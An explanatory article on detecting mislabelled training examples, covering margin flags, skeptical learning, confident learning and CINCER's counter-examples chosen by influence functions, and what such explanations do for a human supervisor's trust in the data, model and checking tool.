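# Explaining to a human supervisor why a model finds a training example suspicious, and what this does for trust in the data and the model

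## Suspicious training examples and the person asked to check them

Machine-learning systems that sort things into categories usually learn from examples that people have already labeled. People make mistakes, so researchers have built tools that flag likely labeling errors for a person to check. Some of these tools also show why each example was flagged. This explanation may help the person correct the label, and it may change how much they trust the data and the system that learns from it.

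MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits that researchers have long used to test their methods. Suppose one image shows an upright stroke with a short bar at the top, and the dataset records it as "1". The image and its recorded answer together are a *training example*, and the recorded answer is its *label*. A *classifier* is a model that assigns an image a probability for each possible label. Say it gives this image 0.88 for "7" and 0.06 for "1". Either the label or the classifier is wrong, and the two probabilities are not enough to tell which.

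Wrong labels in training data are called *label noise*. Some of it is random, like a slip of the finger, but much of it follows a pattern, because people confuse a tiger with a cheetah far more often than with a CD player. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets were wrong, mostly in patterns of this sort. Researchers hold back test sets for grading models and tend to assume they are clean. In MNIST, the paper's method flagged 100 of the 10,000 test images as probable errors, and human checkers confirmed 15. Across all ten datasets, the checkers confirmed about half of the flagged examples, so anyone who does this work should expect many false alarms.

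### The review loop

Tools differ in detail, but when examples arrive one at a time the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. A new example arrives with a label attached.
2. The classifier, trained on everything collected so far, computes its own probabilities for the example. The tool takes the probability of the classifier's preferred label and subtracts the probability of the recorded one. The difference is the *margin*. For the digit it is 0.88 − 0.06 = 0.82.
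3. If the margin falls below a threshold that the designers have chosen, the example joins the training set as it stands. Otherwise the tool raises a *flag*, and the example counts as *suspicious*.
4. A person, the *supervisor*, looks at the flagged example and keeps the label or changes it.
5. The example joins the training set with whatever label the supervisor has left on it, and the tool retrains the classifier.

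*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) sets the threshold at 0.2 in its experiments, low enough for a fairly mild disagreement to raise a flag. The right setting depends on how the burden of answering a question compares with the harm done by a wrong label. A paid annotator will tolerate more questions than someone interrupted during a meal.

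"Suspicion" is the field's term, and in this loop it means only that a margin exceeds a threshold. The classifier has access only to the earlier examples, not the true digit, so Zhang, Passerini and Giunchiglia (2020), in *Dealing with Mislabeling via Interactive Machine Learning*, describe the trigger as a conflict between the person's answer and what the machine has already accumulated. If some of the earlier "7"s are really badly drawn "1"s, the classifier can flag a good "1". A flag on an example that has nothing wrong with it is a *false alarm*.

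At step 4, the supervisor can mistakenly change a correct label (*overcorrection*) or leave a wrong one unchanged (*undercorrection*). Either mistake goes straight into the training set, where it affects which later examples look suspicious.

### Who the supervisor is

The supervisor is sometimes a domain expert. In citizen-science projects, for instance, trained researchers can clean up labels supplied by volunteers or crowd workers. In other projects, crowd workers do the checking. Northcutt and colleagues hired theirs through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and sent each flagged example to five people. The workers chose between the recorded label, the method's alternative, both, or neither, with clear examples of the two categories on screen for comparison. If fewer than three of the five backed the recorded label, it counted as an error. The rule is sensible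 but fallible, since the researchers found some corrections that were wrong even though all five workers had agreed on them.

The third common supervisor is the user of a personal assistant. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes*, give the example of a phone that should remind its owner to take insulin. The phone must infer from sensor readings that she is at home, alone and eating cake, and only she can supply the labels it learns from. She knows better than anyone where she was at noon, but Zhang (2019), in *Personal Context Recognition via Skeptical Learning*, points out that she is not an expert annotator and gets a significant number of labels wrong. She forgets, answers inattentively, or would rather not report what she was doing.

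All these people know something about the subject and usually little about machine learning. They also see little of the system. A supervisor looking at the odd "1" normally sees the image and perhaps the label that the classifier prefers. The supervisor doesn't see the margin, the threshold or the earlier examples that pushed the probability towards "7", and has no indication that some of those examples may themselves be mislabelled.

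### Skeptical learning

In the simplest version of this arrangement, *skeptical learning*, the machine challenges its annotator without giving reasons. Zeni, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge*, in experiments with students who reported their activities through a phone app. The system kept estimates of its own reliability and the student's, and compared them whenever its prediction differed from the student's answer.

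Bontempelli and colleagues rebuilt the method in 2020 because the first version was prone to overconfidence. An overconfident learner keeps challenging a user who has been right all along, and they worried that this would drive users away. Their version ties each challenge to the model's uncertainty about that example. It keeps the original rule that the user's second answer is final. They defend this rule by arguing that users are cooperative and that most errors come from brief lapses in attention. The rule seems reasonable for such errors, but it doesn't help when a user has misunderstood the question, since she will presumably misunderstand it again.

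Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025), in *Help the machine to help you*, tried skeptical learning on students at the University of Trento, 58 of whom supplied sensor data and answers. The app asked every half hour where they were. At seven each evening during the second and third weeks, it also sent a batch of challenges, which were yes-or-no questions about whether the model's label for a certain time was correct. A student who tapped "no" then gave the location again. The screen did not explain why the earlier answer was being questioned.

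On most days, students left more than half of the challenges unanswered. When they answered, they accepted the model's label 25% of the time. When they rejected it, they repeated their original label 80% of the time, or in about 60% of all answered challenges. On average, the model's predictions were no better than those of a variant that never challenged anyone.

The students may have been right to reject the model's suspicions. Bontempelli and colleagues think the students were mostly consistent, but they also suggest that some may have found the contradictions frustrating and rejected them as a matter of course. The comparison of predictions cannot show which explanation is correct, because it treated the students' own labels as the truth. Without seeing reasons for a suspicion, a student also had little to go on beyond memory and mood. The researchers mention that showing past examples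 in support of the suspicion could help with wrong labels from the first week, when the system accepted every answer, but they did not include this in the trial.

### The claim about trust

Teso and colleagues set out to fill this gap in 2021. They call the earlier methods "completely black-box" and argue that a supervisor who never learns why an example looks suspicious will struggle to establish or reject trust in the data and the model. Their system, CINCER, pairs each flagged example with a *counter-example*, an earlier training example that supports the suspicion. The supervisor can then correct either one. One benefit they list is that the supervisor can "justifiably build" trust in the prediction pipeline or, "perhaps more importantly", reject it.

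They state this benefit without testing it. In their experiments, they corrupted a fifth of the training labels at random, counted how many the system cleaned, and scored the resulting classifier's predictions. These are good measures of cleaning, but they don't measure trust, so the claim about trust is best read as a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism.

It is also several hypotheses at once. In one passage the supervisor is to trust or distrust "the data and the model", in another the "prediction pipeline". Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, insist that talk of trust should spell out what the trusted party is supposed to deliver, which they call the contract. There are at least four candidates here:

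- **One flag.** The supervisor believes that this particular label is wrong.
- **The dataset.** The supervisor believes that its labels are accurate enough for the purpose at hand.
- **The model.** The supervisor believes that the classifier will do well on new cases.
- **The checking tool.** The supervisor believes that its flags pick out real errors and do not miss many.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had already drawn part of this distinction, between acting on a single prediction and deciding to deploy a model. The model and the checking tool are harder to separate, because in skeptical learning the same classifier serves as both. They can be separate, though. Northcutt and colleagues used one classifier to flag errors in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and used the corrected labels to evaluate 34 models.

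The odd "1" shows how far trust in the four can diverge. Suppose its label is right, and it was flagged because an earlier image labelled "7" is really a "1". CINCER displays that earlier image. A careful supervisor should now reject the flag and trust the dataset a little less, because it contains a wrong label. The supervisor should also trust the classifier less, at least on digits of this shape, but perhaps trust the tool more, since its false alarm exposed a real labelling error. Asking whether the explanation increased trust therefore makes sense here only if the question specifies what is being trusted.

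The figures from Northcutt and colleagues show the same divergence on a larger scale, with flags far more often correct in the dataset with fewer label errors. In 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts sorted by topic, checkers confirmed 82 of 93 flags, and those errors made up about 1% of the labels. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, they confirmed only 585 of 2,235 flags, but those errors made up nearly 6% of the labels.

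### Justified trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Reliance* is behaviour. A supervisor who changes a label because of a flag is relying on it, however much they say they trust it. Trust and reliance often occur together, but a tired supervisor may accept flags they do not much trust, or one who is confident in their own judgement may overrule a tool they think well of.

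Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts the system's correct output and rejects its incorrect output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI tools for lawyers, reduces this to two rates, one for each behavior. When the output is a flag on a training example, rejecting a correct flag is undercorrection and accepting an incorrect one is overcorrection. Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for these rates. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly, and they argue that trust scores do not measure whether people rely on a system in the right places. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so their results may not apply to domain experts.

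The vocabulary for good trust is less settled. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and *justified* when the person's behaviour suits that trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues use the causal notion, which is more useful for testing the claim about explanations. Warranted trust rises and falls with the real quality of the tool or dataset. A supervisor who accepts every flag from an excellent tool has about the right level of trust, but that trust is unwarranted if they would accept every flag from a bad tool too. Distrust can also be warranted, as when a supervisor loses faith in a dataset because its labels are bad. A good explanation ought to make warranted distrust more common.

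Jacovi and colleagues turn the definition into an experiment: measure trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers usually run a version of this in which they vary the system's trustworthiness and record reliance, which leaves the attitude itself unmeasured. For flagged examples the quality to vary depends on the object of trust:

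| Object of trust | What relying on it looks like | What should move the trust, if it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | Changing the label | Whether this label is in fact wrong |
| The dataset | Using or releasing it without further checks | The share of wrong labels |
| The model | Acting on its predictions | Its accuracy on new cases |
| The checking tool | Following its flags and leaving unflagged examples alone | The share of false alarms and of missed errors |

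Jacovi and colleagues also require that the person have something at stake, as the owner of the insulin reminder does. A crowd worker paid by the task to look at digits has much less at stake, so their answer to a question about trust may not mean much.

Their account sets two conditions for an explanation to produce justified trust. The person must understand how the system really reached its output, and must already have some idea of what good reasoning would look like in that case. The second condition favours showing examples, since someone who has never heard of a margin can still see that a supposed "7" is a "1". The first requires a *faithful explanation*, one that reports what actually caused the flag. In *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023) ask whether the machine is skeptical for the right reasons, which a supervisor can judge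 only if the explanation is faithful. A merely plausible counter-example could win the same agreement from a supervisor while the real cause, perhaps a cluster of wrong labels elsewhere in the data, went uncorrected.

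## How a model comes to suspect an example

Tools differ in how they obtain the prediction they compare with a recorded label, and in how much the two must disagree before the tool flags the example. A faithful explanation of a flag has to reflect those details.

### The margin

The margin needs only the recorded label and the probabilities that the current classifier gives one new example. Take a digit that is harder to read than the earlier one. The classifier gives 0.70 to "7", 0.25 to the recorded "1", and spreads the remaining 0.05 over the other digits:

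margin = P("7") − P("1") = 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45

This margin is above the threshold of 0.2 that Teso and colleagues use, so the tool flags the digit. If the probabilities were 0.55 for "7" and 0.40 for "1", the margin would be 0.15, and the example would enter the training set as a "1" without being flagged, even though the classifier still rated "7" more likely. The margin is zero when the classifier's top label matches the recorded one.

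Very different predictions can have the same margin. If the classifier gave 0.46 to "7" and 0.01 to "1", the margin would again be 0.45. In that case the classifier gives "1" almost no probability but isn't confident in any other digit, whereas in the first case "1" is still a serious candidate. A supervisor who sees only the margin can't tell these cases apart.

The margin also doesn't account for the annotator's label of "1", which is evidence that can outweigh the classifier's. Suppose the classifier's probabilities of 0.70 for "7" and 0.25 for "1" are exactly right for images like this one, and that annotators get one digit in five wrong, choosing the wrong digit at random. They then write "1" for 80% of real "1"s but for only about 2% of real "7"s. Combining this with the classifier's probabilities gives the recorded "1" about a 92% chance of being right, even though the example was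 flagged. If annotators who misread a "7" always write "1", the chance falls to about 59%. The first version of skeptical learning did keep a running estimate of the annotator's reliability, but the margin doesn't include one.

### Confident learning

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) works on a whole dataset at once, whereas the margin suits examples that arrive one at a time. The test-set audit in which checkers confirmed about half of the flags used confident learning.

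It takes two inputs: the recorded labels, and a full set of predicted probabilities for every example. Each prediction must come from a model that did not train on the example in question. The usual way to arrange this is *cross-validation*, in which the researcher splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them, predicts the fourth, and repeats until every part has had its turn. The computation then runs as follows:

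1. For each label, take all the examples that carry it and average the probability the model gives that label. The average becomes the label's own threshold.
2. For each example, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable. This is the example's likely true label.
3. Count the examples in a table, with recorded labels down the side and likely true labels across the top. Examples off the diagonal are suspected errors.
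4. Rescale each row to match the number of examples that carry its label.

The output is a list of suspicious examples and an estimate of the number of errors for each pair of labels. For ImageNet, for instance, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were given the broader label "projectile".

Separate thresholds help because a model can be more confident about some categories than others. In the paper's example, a picture of a dog is labelled "fox", and the thresholds are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "fox". If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "fox" a probability below 0.6, the picture counts as a dog labelled "fox". The "dog" probability could be almost 0.1 lower without changing the result.

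Confident learning may treat the doubtful digit differently from the margin. Suppose images labelled "7" receive an average probability of 0.90 for "7", and images labelled "1" receive an average of 0.85 for "1". Our digit, with 0.70 for "7" and 0.25 for "1", falls below both thresholds, so confident learning leaves it out of the table and doesn't flag it. Quoting only the two probabilities would therefore faithfully explain a margin flag, but an explanation of confident learning's decision would also need to include the thresholds.

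Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that their method finds every label error exactly under certain conditions. One is that mistakes depend only on an example's true category, so every "7" is equally likely to be mislabeled "1", however badly drawn. Another is that true members of a category are more likely to get its label than members of any other category are. The model's probabilities can be wrong, but they must stay on the correct side of the thresholds. Without some condition on the probabilities, they write, "one cannot disambiguate label noise from model noise".

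Cross-validation also takes time. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), confident learning required four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes on a graphics processor for one image model. The paper's alternative, which audits the finished model directly, checked 5,000 examples in 14 seconds.

### Votes and training histories

A tool can also have several classifiers, often of different types, predict the labels of examples held out from their training. Each classifier's top label counts as a vote, and the tool flags an example if most of the votes differ from the recorded label. If the doubtful digit is recorded as "1" and three of five classifiers predict "7" while two predict "1", the tool flags it under a majority rule but not under a rule that requires all five to disagree with the label. A vote count is easy to show to a supervisor, but it can make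 the evidence look stronger than it is. The five classifiers learned from the same labels, so a mistake that occurs often enough in the data can mislead all of them.

*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that majority voting among mixed classifiers has helped in some settings but not others, and that no single detector works reliably across datasets. Its method uses a dataset's characteristics to learn how much weight to give each detector.

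The tool doesn't need held-out data if it tracks the model during training. A neural network goes through its training set many times, and it tends to fit correctly labelled examples early and memorise wrong labels later. At each pass, the tool saves either the probability the model gives the recorded label or the *loss*, which is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, and 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. An example is suspicious if its loss stays high for most of the training. Checking only at the end is riskier, because the network may have memorised the "1" by then, and its prediction would no longer differ from the label. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes a related method, *area under the margin*, which takes the model's raw score for the recorded label, subtracts its highest raw score for any other label, and averages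 the difference over the passes.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many methods for finding wrong labels in 17 combinations of dataset and noise. Each method flagged exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, so the share of errors it missed equals the share of its flags that were false alarms. No method was best in every combination. The steadiest one averaged the probabilities over all the passes and then took a margin between their logarithms. It missed 13% to 35% of the errors in the four settings where errors had arisen naturally. The default form of confident learning sets its own number of flags. When the steadiest method was given the same number in those four settings, confident learning missed 2 to 28 percentage points more of the errors.

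Most methods had more trouble finding label errors that followed a pattern than random ones. In one test, Pickler and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the labels in CIFAR-100 and ranked the examples by their loss at the final training pass. This ranking missed 13% of the errors when the wrong labels were random, but 49% when all the mislabeled examples in a category were given the same wrong label.

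Some other tools flag an example when most of its nearest neighbours have a different label. Others use the internal activity of a language model.

### What a flag can mean

All four methods establish that a label disagrees with what a model learned from other labels. This is a reason to look at the example, but it doesn't prove that the label is wrong. At least four situations can produce the same disagreement, and they call for different responses:

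| What lies behind the flag | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A memo recorded as a letter | Change the label |
| Ambiguous case | A page that is both a form and a questionnaire | Allow both labels, or agree on a rule |
| Rare but correct case | A line of handwriting full of numerals and slashes | Keep the label and perhaps collect more examples like it |
| Model error | A good "1", flagged because earlier "1"s carry the label "7" | Keep the label and look for the cause |

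These situations overlap, since a model is more likely to make errors on rare cases. They are also hard to tell apart by score. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection* notes that wrongly labelled examples often lie close to the boundary between categories, where one would expect to find ambiguous ones too.

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework*, Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026) asked human reviewers to record the cause of each flag. The researchers studied six collections of handwriting in Arabic, Persian, Urdu, Pashto, Hausa and Fulfulde. Each label is the transcription of a whole line, so there is no single pair of probabilities to subtract. Instead, the researchers trained a handwriting recogniser and stopped when its results on separate validation data no longer improved, before it could memorise many wrong transcriptions. They then scored each line by its *character error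 rate*, the number of character changes needed to turn the recogniser's reading into the recorded transcription, divided by the transcription's length. Reviewers inspected lines that scored above 25%. The researchers chose this score partly because reviewers can understand it at once, which would be less true of a loss.

Three of the collections had enough flags for the researchers to check the 50 most suspicious lines in each of the training, validation and test sets. The share that reviewers confirmed as errors ranged from 68% in the test set of Ajami, a collection of West African manuscripts, to 90% in the test set of Muharaf, a collection of historical Arabic manuscripts. The remaining lines, which Al-azzawi and colleagues call "valid but hard", were transcribed correctly, but the recogniser had read them badly. Many had numerals or symbols that were rare in the training data, and others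 were faint, unusually long or crowded with diacritics.

These figures describe only the top of the ranking. In the Ajami test set, a threshold of 25% caught 66% of the errors, and 58% of its flags were correct. Raising the threshold to 80% made 92% of the flags correct but caught only 26% of the errors. Someone working down a ranked list will therefore tend to find more false alarms as they go, and the first fifty flags may lead them to overestimate the tool's accuracy.

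Of the 1,431 errors that reviewers found in Muharaf's training set, 998 involved numerals or writing in the wrong script for the dataset, rather than bad transcriptions. Elsewhere, reviewers also found upside-down lines, stamps and signatures, and images that contained parts of several lines. A supervisor who can only keep or change the label can't fix an upside-down image. Most of the errors that fell below the 25% threshold in Ajami and Muharaf were also in the wrong script, usually isolated numerals. The recogniser often read these correctly, so its output matched the transcription and gave little reason to flag them.

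### When a model learns the errors

Agreement between the model and the label causes much more trouble when the labels repeat a mistake. A clear case is RVL-CDIP, a dataset that researchers use to test document classifiers. It contains 400,000 scanned pages from litigation against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories. The original release did not define the categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote definitions and organised a review of every page.

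Seven student volunteers did most of the labeling over about two years. They received pages in batches of 1,000 from a single category and marked whether each page met that category's definition. The project lead then reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers.

The review found errors in about 10.5% of the labels. About 5.2% of the pages fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. Another 1% remained unresolved. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, and the same mistakes tended to recur. Of the 3,878 pages labeled as letters that received a corrected label, 84% were memos.

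These numbers depend on where the auditors drew the boundaries between categories. They concede that the line between a letter and a memo is "frequently unclear", and another team might have drawn it elsewhere. Agreement between reviewers on a sample of 1,500 pages was substantial, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Even so, a reviewer with a written definition can notice that a whole group of pages is in the wrong category, while a classifier trained on the existing labels has no comparable standard to check them against.

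If many memos carry the label "letter", a classifier that learns from them will give similar memos a high probability of being letters. The prediction matches the recorded label, so the margin is zero. Holding pages out of training doesn't help, because the training, validation and test sets all contain the same kind of mistake, and a model trained on one part learns the convention that produced the errors in the others. Larson and Leach make this objection to confident learning, the area under the margin and ranking by loss, all of which rely on wrong labels being rare.

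Some pages are placeholders that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most of them are labeled "advertisement". The test set contains 54, none of which belongs in any category. All 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every one of them, including the 11 with other labels. A tool that flags disagreement between prediction and label would therefore flag those 11, propose "advertisement" as the correction, and miss the other 43.

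Larson and Leach also ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from eleven models that had trained on the separate training set. The human review had found a wrong or unresolved label on 11.8% of these pages, and the researchers counted both kinds as errors. The results varied with the model:

| Measure | Confident learning, lowest to highest of eleven models |
|---|---|
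| Estimated share of wrong labels | 2.0% to 6.0% |
| Share of pages flagged | 2.2% to 6.6% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 39.7% to 57.1% |
| Share of wrong labels found | 10.5% to 22.8% |

The flags were still worth checking. When the reviewers had a corrected category for a flagged page, the model's prediction matched it in 67% to 89% of cases. The main problem was the errors the method didn't flag. Nearly a third of the test pages labelled "letter" were mislabelled, but on average the method flagged under 6% of the pages with that label and caught about one in eight of the mislabelled ones. A simpler rule, which flags every page whose predicted category differs from its label, found 23.5% to 38.4% of the errors in the test set, with a similar share of false alarms.

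A more accurate classifier would not necessarily have helped. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven, gave the lowest estimate of the error rate and found the smallest share of the errors, possibly because it had learned the mistaken conventions most thoroughly. With any of these models, a supervisor who corrected every flagged error would have left more than three quarters of the wrong labels in place, and would have had to sample the unflagged pages to discover this.

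## Showing the supervisor a conflicting training example

With the tools described so far, the supervisor sees only the flagged example. If a mislabelled example isn't flagged when it is added to the training set, nobody looks at it again. CINCER, which Teso and colleagues built in 2021, gives the supervisor another chance to catch the error, because the mislabelled example may appear later as the counter-example to a newly flagged one.

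A counter-example is therefore meant to explain the suspicion, but it is also a candidate for correction. The best example for explaining the suspicion may be a poor choice for correction, because a typical, correctly labelled image usually explains it better, while a mislabelled one is more useful to correct.

### What a counter-example should be

Teso and colleagues set three requirements for a counter-example. It should be *contrastive*, meaning that it explains why the new example looks suspicious by exposing a possible inconsistency in the data. It should be *influential*, meaning that if its label is wrong, correcting it improves the model as much as possible. And it should be *pertinent*, so that the supervisor can see how it relates to the suspicious example.

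The classifier gave the doubtful digit from the previous section, recorded as "1", a probability of 0.70 for "7" and 0.25 for "1". An earlier image with a very similar shape, recorded as "7", could meet all three requirements. A smudge recorded as "7" might affect the classifier more, but a supervisor who saw it beside the digit would learn little about why the classifier doubted the label.

### The selection rule

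CINCER estimates what would happen to the probability of the suspicious label, *P*, if each earlier example had never been in the training set.

1. Imagine deleting earlier example *k*, retraining the classifier, and computing the probability again. The score of *k* is the new probability minus the old one. If deleting an old "7" raised the probability of "1" from 0.25 to 0.27, that "7" would score 0.02. The example with the highest score becomes the counter-example.

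2. Doing this exactly would take one retraining per training example for every flag. CINCER uses an *influence function* instead, a tool that statisticians devised in the 1970s. It estimates how the model would respond to a tiny change in one example's weight, and then extends that estimate to full removal. Let *n* be the number of training examples and gₖ the *gradient* of the loss on example *k*, a list of numbers that gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Let H be the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves. Removing *k* then shifts the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ gₖ.

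3. Combining this shift with the gradient of *P* gives the change in probability:

   new P − old P ≈ (1/n) (∇P)ᵀ H⁻¹ gₖ

4. Most classifiers train on *cross-entropy*, the negative-logarithm loss described earlier. If gₜ is the gradient of that loss on the suspicious example, then ∇P = −P gₜ. Substituting this gives:

   new P − old P ≈ (P/n) × (−gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gₖ)

*P* and *n* are the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on −gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gₖ. This quantity divided by *n* estimates how much the loss on the suspicious example would fall if the model were trained without *k*, which is the usual measure of *k*'s influence on that example. With cross-entropy, ranking the candidates by contrast therefore also ranks them by influence.

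This equivalence covers only how removing the counter-example influences the suspicious example. The requirement was to improve the model as a whole, and the supervisor relabels the counter-example instead of removing it, which takes away the effect of one label and adds the effect of another. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared removing an example with giving it extra weight, in a model simple enough that both effects could be computed accurately. The training examples ranked differently under the two interventions.

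The flag and the score are also based on different quantities. The flag came from a margin, which compares the probabilities of "7" and "1", but the score tracks only the probability of "1". Removing an old example might raise the probability of "1" and lower that of "9" without changing that of "7". With only two possible labels, this difference disappears, because anything that raises one probability lowers the other.

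### Replacing the Hessian

Step 2 assumes that training has reached a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually break this assumption, because training seldom runs to convergence and the loss can be flat or curve downwards. When the Hessian is inverted at such a point, a nearly flat direction adds a very large term to the score, and a direction that curves downwards contributes with the wrong sign.

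Teso and colleagues replace the Hessian with the *Fisher information matrix*. They compute it by taking the gradient for every label the model might assign to each training input, multiplying each gradient by itself, and averaging the results, weighted by the model's probabilities. Because the matrix is an average of gradients multiplied by themselves, it never has negative curvature. Adding a small positive constant to its diagonal guarantees that it has an inverse.

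*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) shows that the Fisher matrix can replace the Hessian when the model's probabilities match the true distribution of the labels, because the two matrices then approximately agree. In practice, both returned similar examples. A classifier that has learned from many wrong labels may not have probabilities that match the true distribution, so the Fisher matrix's stability and results are better reasons to use it in label cleaning than its closeness to the Hessian.

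The full matrix is also too large for most networks, since it has a row and a column for every parameter. A small image classifier in the experiments of Barshan and colleagues had 24,234 parameters, so its matrix would have about 587 million entries. CINCER's preferred version, *Top Fisher*, uses only the parameters of the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of an image into probabilities. This makes the calculation practical, but it ignores any effect a training example had on the earlier layers.

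### A case with two parameters

Suppose that the last layer has just two parameters. The suspicious example has the gradient (1.2, −0.5). There are two candidates, A with the gradient (−0.8, 0.3) and C with (−0.2, 0.8). The Fisher matrix has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse has 0.5 and 2. The scores are:

A: −[(1.2 × −0.8 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 0.3 × 2)] = 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78

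C: −[(1.2 × −0.2 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 0.8 × 2)] = 0.12 + 0.80 = 0.92

Both scores are positive because each candidate's gradient points broadly away from the suspicious example's, so a change that helps the model fit either candidate makes it fit the suspicious example worse. C has the higher score, so CINCER shows C to the supervisor.

If the identity matrix replaced the inverse Fisher matrix, A would win instead, by 1.11 to 0.64. The first parameter has a large Fisher value, meaning the training data constrain it tightly. The second has a small value, so a single example can move it further. C pushes mainly on the second parameter, and the inverse matrix gives that push four times as much weight as an equal push on the first.

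The supervisor sees none of this. C appears on the screen and A does not, although its score was 85% as high.

### How to read the pair

In a talk about CINCER, Teso and colleagues say that a machine can be skeptical for the right or the wrong reasons. Its reasons are right when the counter-example supporting its suspicion, an earlier training example, is correctly labelled. They are wrong when that example is itself mislabelled, perhaps because of the user's own past mistakes "or lies".

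Since either label can be right or wrong, the supervisor may face any of four situations:

| New label | Counter-example's label | What to change | Does the rule work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The new label | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | The counter-example's label | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both labels | No: the suspicion is correct, but its evidence is bad |
| Right | Right | Nothing | No: the evidence is good, but the suspicion is mistaken |

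The last row is the most troublesome. For example, a "1" with a heavy serif at the top could look so much like an earlier "7" with an unusually short bar that the classifier cannot separate them, even though both labels are correct. The classifier flags the "1", and CINCER displays the "7". A supervisor who follows the rule will see that the "7" is correct, take this as support for the suspicion, and change the correct "1" to "7", an overcorrection that the explanation encouraged.

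If the counter-example is labelled correctly, that confirms only one piece of the evidence for flagging the new image. The supervisor still has to decide what the new image depicts, preferably before looking at the counter-example. If both labels are correct, the classifier has a weakness, and the supervisor has reason to trust it less on digits of this shape but no reason to trust the dataset less.

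In Teso and colleagues' simulations, only about 5% of the queries contained no wrong label, so the case in the last row was rare. It could be much more common elsewhere. In Northcutt and colleagues' audit of real datasets, the human checkers confirmed only about half of the flags. Those checkers saw no counter-examples, and wrong labels in the training data may have caused some of the false alarms. Still, many of the false alarms would probably have produced a pair with two correct labels.

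The rule can mislead in the second row as well. If the counter-example is mislabelled, the classifier loses one piece of evidence, but it usually has many others. For each of 100 images of digits, Barshan and colleagues found the training example with the most influence in favour of the image's label and retrained the model without it. The loss on the image changed by 0.0106 on average. Lowering the loss on our doubtful "1" by the same amount would raise its probability from 0.25 to about 0.253, so it would still be flagged. A single example matters more in a small training set, but even there a faithful explanation would have to make clear that the counter-example is better understood as the largest of many contributions to the flag than as its cause.

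### The 2021 experiments

Teso and colleagues ran their experiments on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Adult (census records), Breast (medical records of tumours) and 20 Newsgroups. They corrupted a fifth of the labels at random and gave new examples one at a time to classifiers ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

In every setting, CINCER cleaned more examples than two simplified versions of the method, and its classifiers scored better on *F1*, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. One simplified version asked the supervisor only about the suspicious example, much as skeptical learning does. The other found a counter-example and, if the supervisor stood by the new label, deleted the counter-example without asking about it.

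Much of CINCER's gain came from cleaning older examples. According to the supplement by Teso and colleagues, counter-examples made up more than 30% of everything CINCER cleaned, and a system that checked only new arrivals could not have reached them. This could be valuable when errors follow a pattern. In RVL-CDIP, for example, thousands of tobacco-company memos carried the label "letter". A correctly labelled memo might be flagged there, and a suitable counter-example would be one of the memos labelled "letter". The supervisor could correct that label and perhaps notice that other memos have the same error. Teso and colleagues used random errors, though, so their results do not establish how often this would happen.

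Although the methods made similar numbers of queries, the supervisor checks two labels per CINCER query and only one in the version without counter-examples, so some of CINCER's advantage may come from the extra checking. A better control is a variant that also shows two examples but picks the counter-example by its closeness to the suspicious one. CINCER with Top Fisher produced more accurate classifiers than this variant in every setting. It also cleaned more labels in every setting except Adult, where the two cleaned the same number. The choice of counter-example therefore matters, beyond the benefit of checking a second label.

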